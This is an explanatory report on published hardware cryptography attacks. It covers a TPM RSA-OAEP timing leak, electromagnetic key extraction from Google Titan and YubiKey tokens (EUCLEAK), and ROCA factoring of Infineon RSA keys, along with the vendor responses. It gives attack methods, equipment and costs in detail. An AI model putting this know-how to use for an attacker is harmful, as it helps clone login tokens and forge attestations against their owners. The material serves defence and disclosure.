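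The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) describes how an attacker can get the secret by timing responses. Intel researchers found the flaw, which is in every version up to 2025 of the reference code that the group publishes to help manufacturers build TPMs. It affects RSA decryption with OAEP, a format that pads a message before encryption.

The attack follows a method that James Manger published in 2001. Anyone can alter an RSA ciphertext so that it decrypts to the remainder left when the original number, multiplied by a chosen factor, is divided by the RSA modulus. The TPM rejects the altered message because its padding is wrong, but the time this takes shows whether the decrypted number began with a zero byte, and so whether it was below a known bound. Each measurement narrows the range in which the original number can lie. The attacker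 uses the new range to choose the next factor and continues until one number is left.

This reveals a single message but not the endorsement key. If that message is the authority's secret, the attacker can obtain a certificate for an attestation key that exists only in software and use it to sign false reports about the machine.

The attack needs about one decryption per bit, or around 2,000 for a typical key, according to Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026). On a TPM that takes 100 milliseconds per decryption, the group's example, the attack takes about three and a half minutes. STMicroelectronics estimates two hours for its own chips. Unlike the remote attack on StrongSwan, this one requires privileged access to the machine. But attestation exists largely to detect machines with malicious administrators or compromised operating systems, and those attackers already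 have that access.

Manufacturers build on the same reference code, so one mistake can appear in many products. *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026), a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates disclosures, covers 37 companies and projects. On 12 August it listed AMD and Intel as affected, four others as unaffected, and the other 31 as unknown. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* includes the EPYC 4004 and 4005 series of server processors. AMD had sent computer manufacturers corrected firmware for both series at the end of May.

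The advice about existing keys is much clearer than it was in 2019. The Trusted Computing Group strongly recommends that owners revoke all attestation keys after updating an affected TPM and issue new certificates. It also wants verifiers to plan to stop trusting RSA endorsement keys and use elliptic-curve ones, which the PC standard has required manufacturers to certify since 2020. Verifiers that still need RSA can limit how long a TPM has to respond. If the TPM in the example has to answer within 100 seconds, an attacker has time for only 1,000 decryptions, less than half the number the attack requires.

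Deadlines matter because firmware updates reach TPMs slowly. Each update needs work from both the TPM's manufacturer and the computer's, and some TPMs may let an attacker reinstall the old version afterwards. The Trusted Computing Group therefore advises checking TPMs for the flaw repeatedly, even after an update. STMicroelectronics' *Applicability of security vulnerability TCG VRT0011 on STSAFE-TPM products* (2026) offers new firmware for two models and lists the company's newest generation as unaffected. For eight older models it offers no update, only the workarounds of elliptic-curve keys and deadlines. One of the eight is the ST33TPHF2ESPI, which Moghimi and colleagues broke in 2019.

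## How were keys read from security keys by their electromagnetic emissions?

Timing a whole signature, as in TPM-Fail, gives an attacker only one measurement per signature, while a probe held over the chip can give millions. The probe is a loop of wire. When the current in the chip changes, so does the magnetic field around it, which drives a tiny current in the loop. An oscilloscope records that current as a trace, in which the separate steps of a computation are often visible. Researchers at NinjaLab, a small security company in Montpellier, used this method to extract ECDSA keys from two login tokens, Google's Titan Security Key (published in 2021) and Yubico's YubiKey 5Ci (published in 2024).

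### Cloning a login token

Security keys are login tokens that follow a standard called FIDO. When the owner registers a token with a website, the token creates a new ECDSA key pair for that account and sends the website the public key. At each login, the website sends a random challenge, and the token signs it together with the website's identity. A fake site that tricks someone into typing a password therefore cannot use the token's signature on the real site.

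Not even the owner can copy the private key out of the token. Anyone who extracts it can build a clone, a program that signs just as the token would. Roche and colleagues describe a possible attack in which a thief gets the victim's password, perhaps through a fake website, and borrows the token for some hours. The thief records the token's emissions while it signs thousands of challenges, then puts it back. The clone works until the owner removes the token from the account, which an owner who has noticed nothing has no reason to do.

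Google had said that the token's secure element was "designed to resist physical attacks aimed at extracting firmware and secret key material". At a conference in 2018, the researchers asked a Google speaker whether his team had tried recent side-channel methods on the new product. They got no clear answer but received a free sample. It contained an NXP A7005a chip, not the Titan chip used in Google's servers.

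### Practising on a smart card

A FIDO token neither reveals its private keys nor accepts keys from outside, so the researchers practised on a smart card first. Using NXP's datasheet and public certification reports, they found a family of cards with the same cryptographic code as the token, sold online for about 20 euros each. These cards run programs written by the customer in a version of Java. The researchers loaded a program that signed with their own keys, so they could compute every nonce. The card's emissions during a signature closely resembled the token's.

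To reach the token's chip, the researchers softened the plastic casing with hot air, cut it open, and dissolved the package over the silicon with acid. The chip still worked afterwards. They then placed a probe with a coil half a millimetre wide just above the chip. The measuring set-up, including the computer, cost about 10,000 euros.

On the practice card a signature took 73 milliseconds. The chip spent 43 of them computing kG, the nonce times the curve's starting point, in 128 nearly identical rounds. This suggested that each round processed two bits of the 256-bit nonce, but many algorithms work that way. To find out which one NXP had used, the researchers had the card verify signatures instead of making them. Verification involves no secret, so NXP had switched off some of the protections, presumably for speed. Without them, the researchers could easily tell doublings from additions,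 and the order of these operations revealed the algorithm.

NXP's code adds two zeros to the front of the nonce k and splits it into an upper and a lower half of 129 bits each. In every round, it takes one bit from each half. Because k = 2^129·(upper half) + (lower half), a single doubling per round serves both halves. After the doubling, the code adds a point from a small precomputed table.

| Upper bit | Lower bit | Point the code adds |
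|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A random entry from the table, with the result discarded |
| 0 | 1 | G |
| 1 | 0 | 2^129·G |
| 1 | 1 | G + 2^129·G |

The first row is a dummy addition, the usual constant-time precaution. The code also runs every round regardless of the nonce, so a timing attack like TPM-Fail would not have worked here.

### Which bits leaked

The emissions still differed slightly depending on which point the code was using. The difference appeared at four brief moments in each round, which the researchers found only after many failed attempts. The chip's clock was unsteady and the code contained pauses of varying length, so the same step fell at a different place in every trace. The researchers had to line up the traces piece by piece before they could see any pattern.

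Because of the dummy additions, an attacker could be sure of some zeros but never of a one. If the trace shows that the code added G, the upper bit is 0. If it shows 2^129·G, the lower bit is 0. In both cases the other bit could be 1, or it could also be 0 and the addition a dummy. With perfect measurements this would reveal about 88 bits of each nonce, at random positions. In practice the lower bits leaked so faintly that the researchers read them correctly only about 80% of the time, and they used only the upper ones.

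Attackers usually read such a signal by training a classifier on a device whose key they know and then applying it to the target. Roche and colleagues doubted that this would work, because the practice card and the token had different packages and they could not put the probe in exactly the same place on both. They therefore used unsupervised clustering, in which an algorithm groups measurements by similarity without labelled examples. They did use the practice card to choose which moments in each round to compare.

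They could also check the sorting without knowing the key. The code adds G in the quarter of rounds where the bit pair is 01. Another quarter have 00, and half of those use G for the dummy addition. The upper bit should therefore look like 0 in three-eighths of the rounds. If the smaller of the algorithm's two groups held roughly that share, the algorithm had probably found the right distinction, and that group contained the zeros.

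The algorithm also gave each reading a confidence score. On the practice card, 92.7% of the bits it labelled as zeros were zeros. Keeping only readings with at least 95% confidence raised this to 99% but discarded about two-fifths of the readings. Recording the 4,000 traces from the card took about four hours.

### Six thousand signatures from the Titan

The attack on the card succeeded on 29 June 2020, and the one on the Titan followed three days later. Recording 6,000 traces took about six hours and filled three terabytes. A security key normally waits for its owner to touch it before signing, but the FIDO standard of the time also allowed requests that skip the touch, so nobody had to touch the key for each of the 6,000 signatures. The researchers point out that refusing such requests would hinder an attacker, but the key would no longer comply fully with the standard.

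With more traces to choose from, the researchers raised the confidence threshold to 98%. This left 156 nonces with at least five known zeros in a row, though they later learned that 7 of these were wrong. They ran the lattice calculation on random subsets of 80 nonces and recovered the private key after a few tens of attempts.

They seem to have been lucky. A random choice of 80 of the 156 nonces avoids all seven wrong ones only about once in 180 draws, and the calculation then succeeds about half the time, so it takes around 360 draws on average. At 100 seconds each, that is still only ten hours on a desktop computer. With BKZ, which needs only 60 nonces, a random choice avoids the wrong ones about once in 33 draws.

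The attacker needs the token for about ten hours in all to get the key for one account, and must make a separate recording for every other account on the token. The researchers did not find a way to open the casing and reassemble it undamaged, so an owner who gets the token back will probably suspect something.

The researchers carried out the full attack on two products, the practice card and the American version of the Titan token. Two other families of NXP cards and the European Titan had similar emissions. NXP confirmed that the flaw was in every version of its elliptic-curve library up to 2.9 on two lines of chips. The researchers believe the affected products also include the YubiKey Neo, an older Yubico token, and several tokens from Feitian, the company that designed the Titan token for Google.

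### Blinding the nonce

One remedy they propose is blinding, which means mixing a secret with a fresh random number before computing with it, in a way that cancels out of the result. For kG, the chip can replace k with k + ρ·n, where ρ is random. The multiples of G repeat after n steps, so the extra term doesn't change the result. In the earlier example with n = 101 and k = 4, choosing ρ = 7 gives 711, and 711G is the same point as 4G. But the chip now works through the bits of 711 instead of 4, and next time it will work through the bits of another number.

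The random number must be long, and Roche and colleagues recommend at least 128 bits for this curve. Blinding doesn't stop the chip from leaking, but it makes the leaked bits much harder to use. Roche and colleagues also propose removing the leak altogether by having the chip change the numerical form in which it stores the table's points each time it reads one, so that the emissions no longer identify the entry.

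In 2021 the researchers advised people who might face this sort of attacker to switch to a token with no known vulnerability. The YubiKey 5, which Roche later called certainly the most widespread token of its kind, would have been an obvious choice, but its Infineon chip had a worse leak that nobody had yet published. The flaw had been in Infineon's library for about 14 years, through some 80 certification evaluations.

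### An inversion whose duration varied

Roche began with another smart card, the Feitian A22, which has an Infineon chip similar to the YubiKey's. He found no weakness in the computation of kG, but the chip also computes k⁻¹, the inverse of the nonce mod n, near the end of each signature, and the time this took varied between signatures.

Infineon's library finds the inverse with the extended Euclidean algorithm. The algorithm divides n by the number to be inverted, then divides that number by the remainder, and continues in this way until nothing remains. It assembles the inverse from the quotients along the way. With n = 101, inverting 4 takes two divisions:

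101 = 25 × 4 + 1
4 = 4 × 1

Inverting 31 takes four:

101 = 3 × 31 + 8
31 = 3 × 8 + 7
8 = 1 × 7 + 1
7 = 7 × 1

The quotients 3, 3, 1 and 7 are enough to reconstruct the number, because

101/31 = 3 + 1/(3 + 1/(1 + 1/7))

An attacker who could read every quotient from a trace would therefore learn the whole number from a single signature. About half of the quotients are enough, because they determine the fraction closely and n is public.

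Infineon had protected this step by blinding. The chip picks a random number m, called a mask, and inverts k′ = m·k mod n instead of k. It then multiplies the result by m to get k⁻¹. In the example, let k = 4 and m = 33. Their product, 132, leaves remainder 31. The chip inverts 31 to get 88, and 88 × 33 leaves remainder 76, the inverse of 4. The trace contains the divisions for 31, from which an attacker can learn nothing about 4 without the mask.

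Infineon's mask did not keep the nonce secret because it was short enough to guess. It was 32 bits long and always odd, which leaves about two billion possibilities. An attacker who has recovered k′ can try each one, compute the nonce it implies, and check whether that nonce produces the first half of the signature. Pollard's kangaroo method is faster and needs on the order of 65,000 steps. A 64-bit mask would have raised this only to about four billion steps, which a computer can also manage, so Roche recommends a mask as long as the nonce.

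Roche inferred that there was a mask from the number of divisions in the trace. When the card verified a signature, it inverted a public number without any protection, and the count matched the algorithm exactly. When the card made a signature, the counts had the right distribution overall but were wrong for the particular nonces, so the chip was evidently inverting something other than the nonce itself. Roche took ten signatures with known nonces and tried every mask of up to 32 bits. For eight of them, only one mask fitted the trace, and he used finer timing details to identify the other two. The mask may also explain why Moghimi and colleagues, when they timed an Infineon TPM from outside, saw signing times that varied but were unrelated to the nonce.

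### Minutes with a YubiKey

At first Roche could tell from each division only roughly how much longer one number was than the other. This was too little to recover the nonce, and he gave up in the summer of 2023. He returned to the project early in 2024 and found that the division routine leaked too. The routine works like long division in binary, except that it sometimes subtracts too much and corrects the error in the next step. The shape of the trace depended on these corrections.

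Still, the trace did not always determine the quotient, so Roche's program guesses the first few bits of k′, computes what the first divisions would look like, and drops every guess that doesn't match the trace. It then extends the remaining guesses by a few more bits and repeats. On the practice card, this took about four million trial runs of the algorithm.

The attack needs no lattice calculation, because it recovers a complete nonce from one signature. It also works with cruder measurements than the Titan attack required. Roche looked for differences in duration instead of slight differences in signal strength, so he could leave the chip's package sealed and only had to get through the token's plastic case.

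He then spent about five minutes recording 200 signatures from a YubiKey 5Ci whose private key he did not know. His catalogue of trace shapes, built on the practice card, did not cover divisions in which the two numbers differed greatly in length, so he kept only the six signatures that had none of these in their first half. He recovered the key from five of them. In the sixth, he had misread the trace in two places.

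The analysis took about a day, and Roche spent nearly all of it matching shapes by hand. He estimates that a program could do the same in less than an hour. He used an oscilloscope that added about 30,000 euros to the cost of the set-up, but he is confident that the 10,000-euro version would have been good enough.

Roche estimates that a thief would need the token for less than an hour in total, but this assumes a reliable way to open and reclose it, which he did not look for. He cut one YubiKey open along its edge in a few minutes and dug a hole in another in seconds, but neither would have passed for new afterward. As with the Titan, the thief must record emissions separately for each account's key, but has to open the case only once.

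What else the thief needs to know depends on the account. According to Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024), some websites ask for the token as soon as the user has typed a username, so the thief may need only the username. Accounts with stricter settings also require the token's PIN or a fingerprint. Each token also holds an attestation key, which it uses to prove to a website that it is a genuine YubiKey. Yubico warns that someone who extracted this key could make counterfeit tokens that pass the check.

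### What the evidence shows for TPMs

Roche examined four Infineon-based products, and he did not take the attack equally far on all of them.

| Product | What Roche did | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Feitian A22 smart card | Full attack with a key he had set | Recovered the masked nonce, which leads to the key |
| YubiKey 5Ci | Full attack with an unknown key | Recovered the key |
| Optiga Trust M, a newer secure element | Recorded signatures and verifications | Saw the same leak during verification, but did not test the mask used in signing |
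| Optiga TPM | Recorded 200 verifications | Saw what looked like the inversion, with the expected number of divisions |

The TPM was the hardest to study. Each verification command took about a second, and the trace did not show where the elliptic-curve computation began. Roche found it by switching to a longer curve and looking for the part of the trace that got longer. The trace lacked a stage that the older chips went through, which suggested that Infineon had revised the library. The signal was also weaker. Roche concedes that the recordings do not prove that the TPM still leaked in a way an attacker could use.

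In his conclusions, he goes further and lists Infineon's TPMs among the products with a confirmed flaw, and NinjaLab's summary page states that all existing versions are affected. His reasoning was partly that Infineon had neither confirmed nor denied his findings when he described them to the company.

Better evidence came later, when the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, said it had recertified several Infineon TPMs whose new software fixed EUCLEAK. The BSI was answering heise online, a German news site that had passed on Roche's question about whether other certified products had the flaw. The flaw therefore affected TPMs too. But Roche did not extract a key from one, and an attacker would face a weaker signal than the YubiKey's and whatever else had changed in the library.

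### New firmware and old chips

Infineon fixed the flaw by making the mask as long as the nonce. The inversion time still varies, but an attacker can no longer learn anything about the nonce from it. Infineon could instead have computed k⁻¹ as k^(n−2) mod n, which gives the same result when n is prime and can use the same sequence of steps for every nonce. Infineon offered Roche a TPM with the corrected library to test, but he declined because it would have been difficult to confirm that the mask was longer without the source code.

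By March 2025, Roche had listed corrected versions of the library for three of Infineon's four families of security chips, along with new TPM firmware. The oldest family, which the YubiKey uses, had no corrected version. Roche also noted that Infineon had made no public statement. The certificate that BSI (2024) issued on 2 October for one of the corrected TPM versions describes the new software only as containing "optimizations and bugfixes".

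Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own when Roche contacted the company in April 2024. Tokens with the new library, firmware version 5.7, began shipping on 21 May. Roche recorded the emissions of two of them and found that this attack no longer works. Owners of older tokens cannot install the new version. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that Yubico blocks updates by setting fuses on the chip, because the company believes an update mechanism could introduce new vulnerabilities. Yubico has no replacement programme, since it rates the flaw as moderate, at 4.9 out of 10, and considers owners safe if they keep hold of their tokens.

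The same applies to older units of the YubiHSM 2, a small Yubico device that stores signing keys for organisations, although an attacker would also have to log in to it. Yubico advises users who can choose the type of signature to avoid ECDSA and use RSA or Ed25519, another elliptic-curve scheme. FIDO logins use ECDSA by default.

The Swiss company Swissbit learned in September 2024 that its iShield Key 1 also had the flaw. It corrected the product in October, but Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* says that devices already sold cannot be patched. Roche also names electronic passports, cryptocurrency wallets and cars as products that might be affected, but he tested none of them. A product with an Infineon chip is not necessarily vulnerable, because some manufacturers write their own cryptographic code. German identity cards contained chips from the affected series between 2013 and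 2020. The BSI told heise online that the cards are safe because no official document on the German market combines these chips with Infineon's library.

### Counters that expose a clone

Websites can limit the damage even when the token has no fix. A FIDO token counts its signatures and includes the current count in each one, and the website stores the last count it received. If a clone logs in with a count of 51 and the owner's real token then also sends 51, the count has not increased. This indicates that two devices are using the same key, so the website should lock the account.

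The clone can still log in before it is detected, and one login can be enough to copy a mailbox. In both of its reports, NinjaLab expects the account to lock the next time the owner logs in. Detection could come later, because the token's counter advances by hundreds or thousands while the thief records its emissions. The website receives none of those values, so the clone can use them. Detection also depends on each website checking the counter.

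### A reproduction with a home-made probe

NCC Group, a security consultancy, made the main published attempt to repeat the work outside NinjaLab. In *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, Kondziela (2025) describes how his team had two weeks in late 2024 to reproduce what had taken Roche two years. Commercial probes would not have arrived in time, so the team made one from thin cable, winding the half-millimetre loop around a drill bit and protecting it with copper tube from a discarded thermocouple. They used a relay to imitate a finger on the token's touch sensor.

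With this equipment they captured complete signatures and could make out the inversions, including the fine details that carry the leak. They ran out of time before they could get the slightly cleaner signal they needed and do the analysis that turns traces into a key. NCC Group writes on the paper's web page that the team managed to "successfully replicate this attack", but in the paper itself Kondziela claims only to have captured the signal.

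Swissbit considers the attack feasible only for states and attackers with similar resources, but the NCC Group experiment suggests that a competent electronics laboratory with Roche's report could at least take the measurements. The analysis may be harder, but once someone has written a working program for it, any number of people could run it.

### Whether to keep using the tokens

In both reports, NinjaLab advises people to keep using the affected tokens. The tokens mainly protect against phishing, the theft of passwords through fake websites, which an attacker can attempt remotely against thousands of people at once. To extract a secret key, an attacker must get hold of the token, open it, and either return it or use the clone before the owner reacts. Someone who stops using a token for fear of this attack loses its protection against phishing. Roche also prefers a product with a vulnerable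 secure element to one with none.

The practical advice for most owners is to keep track of the token, set a PIN where the website supports it, and promptly remove a lost token from every account. Yubico adds that organisations can require staff to log in with the token more often, so that people notice sooner when one is missing. Frequent logins offer less protection against a thief who needs the token for under an hour.

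Swissbit, however, tells people whom a state might target to stop using its older tokens for passwordless logins, which rely on the token and its PIN alone. Such a login is supposed to require both, but on the affected models an attacker who has the token can extract the key without the PIN, so the PIN no longer protects the account.

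## How could Infineon's RSA keys be broken from the public key alone?

An attacker using ROCA needs only the public key and a long computation, whereas the attacks on TPMs and login tokens required a working chip to make signatures while the attacker timed or recorded it. In 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that a software library for Infineon's security chips had been generating breakable RSA keys since 2012 at the latest. They estimated that at least tens of millions of devices had the flaw.

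### Infineon's shortcut to a prime

An RSA key begins with two secret prime numbers, p and q, of equal length. The public key consists of their product, N, and an exponent e, usually 65,537. The private key is a number d for which e·d leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Anyone who can factor N into p and q can compute d, but factoring is extremely hard with random primes. The largest factored RSA number listed in *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures* had 829 bits. Factoring it in 2020 took 2,700 core-years, the equivalent of one processor core running for 2,700 years. Most RSA keys in 2017 had 2,048 bits.

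To find a prime, software usually draws random odd numbers and tests each one until one passes. Among 1,024-bit odd numbers about one in 355 is prime, and every test is slow on a small chip. A chip can save time by trying only numbers that have no small factors. Infineon's library built such numbers with the formula

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is the product of the first few dozen or few hundred primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on), depending on the key length, and is the same in every chip. For 2,048-bit keys it is the product of the first 126 primes, up to 701. Only k and a are random. (The number 65,537 is also the usual public exponent, but that plays no part in the flaw.) No power of 65,537 shares a factor with M, so none of those 126 primes can divide p. This raises the share of candidates that are prime to about one in 61.

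The formula makes the primes much less random than they should be. M has 971 bits and p has 1,024, so k has only about 53. The exponent a adds about 256 bits, because the powers of 65,537 modulo M start to repeat after roughly 2^256 steps. Together they give p about 309 bits of randomness, while a properly random prime of this length has more than 1,000. For the primes in 512-bit keys, Nemec and colleagues count 99 bits of randomness instead of 256.

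The structure of the primes made the keys breakable, because someone who guesses the value of a correctly has only the 53 bits of k left to find. The lost randomness alone would not have broken the keys, since nobody can search 2^309 possibilities. The chip's random number generator worked properly.

Joye and Paillier published a similar method for smart cards in 2006 that does not have this flaw. It starts each search from a fresh random number, whereas Infineon's library used only powers of a fixed number. In *Reconstructing ROCA* (2017), Bernstein and Lange guessed that Infineon had oversimplified Joye and Paillier's method.

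### Recognising a weak key

The structure of the primes carries over to the public key. Multiplying p by q gives several terms that are multiples of M, plus the product of two powers of 65,537, which is itself a power of 65,537. If b is the exponent for q, then

N ≡ 65537^(a+b) (mod M)

In a small example, M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Dividing 65,537 by 210 leaves 17, so the powers of 65,537 leave the same remainders as the powers of 17: 17, 79, 83, 151, 47, 169, 143, 121, 167, 109, 173 and 1, and then the list repeats. With k = 4 and a = 1, the formula gives the prime p = 857. With k = 3 and an exponent of 5, it gives the prime q = 677. Their product, N = 580,189, leaves remainder 169 when divided by 210, which is the sixth number on the list because the exponents 1 and 5 add up to 6.

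The product of two ordinary primes above 7 could leave any of 48 remainders, and 12 of them are on the list, so a quarter of ordinary keys would pass this small test by chance. With the M that Infineon used for 512-bit keys, the product of the first 39 primes, the chance falls to one in 2^154. The same test works for longer keys, since their M contains the same 39 primes. Finding the exponent behind a remainder is easy for M because all its prime factors are small, though it is hard for most large moduli. The test takes microseconds, and it gave the right answer for every key Nemec and colleagues tried, three million from Infineon's library and one million from OpenSSL.

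The researchers who found the flaw announced it on 16 October 2017 and released the test so that owners could check their keys, but withheld the factoring method for two weeks. The delay gave little protection, because Bernstein and Lange saw in the test's source code that an Infineon key always leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, and 1, 10 or 26 when divided by 37. Powers of 10 leave the same remainders. Bernstein and Lange worked out the main ideas of the attack within a day, and within a week they had software that ran 5 to 25% faster than the announced version.

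### Finding a prime from half of it

Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 that someone who knows half the bits of p can efficiently compute the rest. The best-known version of his method starts from the first or last bits. For Infineon's keys, the attacker instead guesses a, which gives the remainder of p modulo M, and then has to find k.

Take N = 580,189 again, and suppose the attacker has guessed that a = 1. Then p = 210k + 17. The primes must be somewhere near 760, the square root of N, so k is at most about 4. The attacker writes down expressions in x that are multiples of p when x = k:

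- N itself, which is always a multiple of p.
- x + 185,108, which comes from multiplying 210x + 17 by the inverse of 210 modulo N.
- x² − 169,702, which comes from multiplying the previous expression by x − 185,108 and removing multiples of N.

Adding whole multiples of these expressions gives another multiple of p at x = k. The attacker looks for a sum with small coefficients. This is the same task as finding a short vector in the attacks on ECDSA, and lattice reduction does it here too:

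7(x² − 169,702) − 50(x + 185,108) + 18 × 580,189 = 7x² − 50x + 88

For whole numbers x from 0 to 4, the right-hand side lies between 0 and 88. At x = k it must be a multiple of p, and the only multiple of p in that range is zero. So k solves the ordinary equation 7x² − 50x + 88 = 0. The only whole-number solution is 4, which gives p = 857. If the guess at a is wrong, the result does not divide N, and the attacker tries the next value.

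For a 2,048-bit key, Nemec and colleagues used higher powers of x and a lattice with 13 rows, and each guess took about 0.2 seconds. The method works as long as M is larger than the fourth root of N, which means M has at least half as many bits as p.

### Dropping primes from M

Trying every a for a 2,048-bit key would take about 2^255 guesses. But M has 971 bits, and the method needs a modulus of only about 512 bits. If p has the special form for M, it also has it for any divisor of M, so the attacker can remove some of the small primes from M and work with a smaller modulus, M′.

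In the example, dropping 7 leaves M′ = 30. The powers of 17 modulo 30 are 17, 19, 23 and 1, so the attacker has to try four guesses instead of twelve. The fourth root of N is about 27.6, so 30 is just large enough. The unknown multiplier grows from 4 to 28, so each guess takes more work to test.

The number of guesses depends on which primes are dropped. Dropping 5 instead of 7 would have left six guesses. For 512-bit keys, dropping the single prime 167 shortens M by only 7.4 bits but divides the number of guesses by 83. Nemec and colleagues searched for the M′ that minimised the total time, a search needed only once for each key length. The test also reveals the sum of the two exponents, so an attacker can search half the range and be sure of finding either p's exponent or q's. For 2,048-bit keys, the number of guesses falls from 2^254 to 2^34, according to Ansper and Buldas's slides, *Attacks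 against RSA and its Implementations* (2017).

### The price of a key

| Key length in bits | Guesses | Time per guess | Total on one core | Price on Amazon's cloud, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2^19 | 12 ms | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 | 2^29 | 15 ms | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 | 2^34 | 0.2 s | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 | 2^99 | 19 minutes | 3 × 10^25 years | $8 × 10^27 |
| 4,096 | 2^55 | 1.1 s | 1.3 billion years | $366 billion |

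These figures are for the worst case, and the average is half as much. Attackers can divide the guesses among any number of computers, so a thousand cores could factor any 2,048-bit Infineon key in under two months. An attacker who already owned the computers would pay at most $944 for electricity. Factoring one of these keys takes about a twentieth of the work that went into factoring the 829-bit number with random primes.

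Nemec and colleagues factored randomly chosen keys of 512 and 1,024 bits. For 2,048 bits, they generated 137,000 keys on a card, used the private keys to pick the 24 that would take the fewest guesses, and factored each of those within a week. The figure of 141 years is an extrapolation from the time per guess, but a fairly safe one, because every guess takes about the same time.

A later master's thesis from the University of Tartu, *ROCA rünnaku optimiseerimine (CVE-2017-15361)*, used further regularities in the cards' keys to cut the attack's worst-case computing time for 2,048-bit keys from 140.8 core-years to 35.2 for 90% of keys and 70.4 for the rest. At Amazon's 2017 prices, the worst case for most keys would cost about $10,000.

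The table also shows that a 4,096-bit key is easier to break than a 3,072-bit one. This is because Infineon's library used the same M for a range of key lengths and switched to a larger one at 992, 1,984 and 3,968 bits. Just above a switch, M is almost as long as the prime, so an attacker can drop a large part of it. As keys get longer within a range, the prime grows while M stays the same, so the attacker can drop less. At 3,072 bits the attacker needs 768 of M's 971 bits and can drop only a few of its prime factors. At 3,936 bits the attacker would need 984 bits, more than M has, so the method no longer applies.

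The two most common key lengths, 1,024 and 2,048 bits, are both just above a switch. *ROCA* (2017), the disclosure page from CRoCS, the Czech laboratory where most of the team worked, gives the breakable ranges as 512 to 704, 992 to 1,216 and 1,984 to 2,144 bits. A 1,280-bit key, which falls outside these ranges, was therefore harder to break than a 2,048-bit one.

### Where the weak keys were

Nemec and colleagues ran their test on every large collection of public keys they could get, and gathered small samples where no collection existed.

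| Source | Sample | Keys or devices with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops with TPMs | 41 models | 10 |
| Estonian identity cards | 130,152 citizens | 71,417 |
| Estonian e-resident cards | 4,414 people | 4,414 |
| PGP, for email encryption and signatures | About 9 million keys | 2,892, of which 956 had a breakable length |
| GitHub developers' login keys | 4.7 million keys | 447, of which 237 had a breakable length |
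| Web certificates | More than 100 million | 15 keys |
| Payment cards | 13 cards | 0 |

The small numbers for PGP and GitHub understate the risk, because people who keep a key in a chip tend to have something worth protecting. Some of the GitHub keys gave access to widely used projects, where an attacker could have inserted malicious code. Nearly all the web certificates with weak keys referred to industrial control systems. Most of the PGP keys seem to have come from the YubiKey 4. Yubico had recommended generating PGP keys on a computer and copying them to the token, so that the owner would have a backup, and keys made this way didn't have the flaw. FIDO logins were also safe from ROCA because they use elliptic-curve keys, but Infineon's code for those keys had a separate flaw that led to EUCLEAK.

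The storage root key may be the most damaging TPM key for an attacker to factor. A TPM has room for only a few keys, so it encrypts the others with this one and stores them on the computer's disk. Someone who factors the storage root key can decrypt them all, including attestation keys, and then sign false reports about the machine. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, can require both the TPM and a PIN. Nemec and colleagues explain that someone who stole a laptop with this setup could factor the storage root key and decrypt the disk without the TPM checking the PIN. They did not try this, partly because of the cost of factoring the key.

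A weak endorsement key would have been harder to deal with, because the manufacturer installs it permanently. But Svenda and colleagues did not find the telltale structure in the two endorsement keys they had from Infineon TPMs with firmware that generates ROCA keys. Infineon had evidently generated the endorsement keys outside the chip and loaded them during manufacture. Because the sample was so small, other models may differ.

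### Estonia blocks its identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to sign documents, file tax forms, manage companies and vote online. A public lookup service provides the cards' public keys. Nemec and colleagues used it to sample the keys of about a tenth of the population, and an attacker could have used it too.

The researchers told Infineon in the first week of February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before going public. Meanwhile, large users were supposed to hear from their suppliers or through confidential memos within the EU's electronic-identity scheme. According to *sec-certs* (2023), a study of security certificates and vulnerability records, the Estonian government did not learn from the memo that its cards had the flaw. The public vulnerability record would not have helped much either. The copy on Shodan (2017), a search engine for internet-connected devices, lists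 TPM firmware and mentions BitLocker, the YubiKey 4 and Chrome OS, but no smart cards. Most of Infineon's smart cards contained the same library, according to *sec-certs*.

Estonia blocked the cards on 3 November, four days after the factoring method appeared, and began issuing new certificates for them. SecurityWeek put the number of cards at about 760,000. Officials said they had no evidence of identity theft, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). An attacker factors a key on their own computers, so there would have been little evidence to find.

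Bernstein and Lange's best guess was that serious attackers had discovered the flaw years earlier. They had no direct evidence, but a 2016 paper by some of the researchers who later disclosed the flaw had already reported that Infineon's keys were visibly non-random. Anyone with a collection of keys could have noticed this.

Bernstein and Lange also disputed an official assurance that the cost of breaking the keys ruled out large-scale vote fraud. The assurance seems to have rested on a price of €80,000 per card, or €60 billion for all 750,000. Bernstein and Lange put the cost thousands of times lower. The published figures support a cost hundreds of times lower. Not counting the computers, breaking a key takes at most $944 of electricity, or about $240 for most keys with the improvements from Tartu. The total for all cards matters little to an attacker who wants to sign as one particular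 official.

### Why an update was not enough

A firmware update changes how a chip generates new keys but doesn't protect the keys it has already generated, because each N still has the same two factors. After TPM-Fail, a key was safe if nobody had timed its signatures before the update, but a ROCA key stays exposed to anyone who has the public key, and factoring it gets easier as computers and methods improve.

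The owner therefore has to create a new key, obtain a new certificate and revoke the old one, so that others stop accepting it. Even this does not protect secrets already encrypted with the old key. PGP encrypts messages to a long-term key, so someone who recorded a victim's email years ago can factor the old key and read the messages. In a TPM, the storage root key stays in place until someone takes ownership of the module again, so a user who only installs the new firmware keeps the weak key.

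Nemec and colleagues expected that organisations would have to replace whole laptops, but Infineon produced corrected TPM firmware. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had released updates and instructions by the time of the announcement. Smart cards were harder to fix because they usually store the library in read-only memory. In *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017), CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer emergency team, recommended replacing both the vulnerable keys and the devices.

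Only the generation of RSA keys was faulty, so CRoCS suggested that owners who could not replace a device generate the key on a computer and import it, or switch to elliptic-curve keys. As a last resort, an owner could have the device generate a key of a length that the attack could not break, such as 3,936 bits, though a better attack might break it later.

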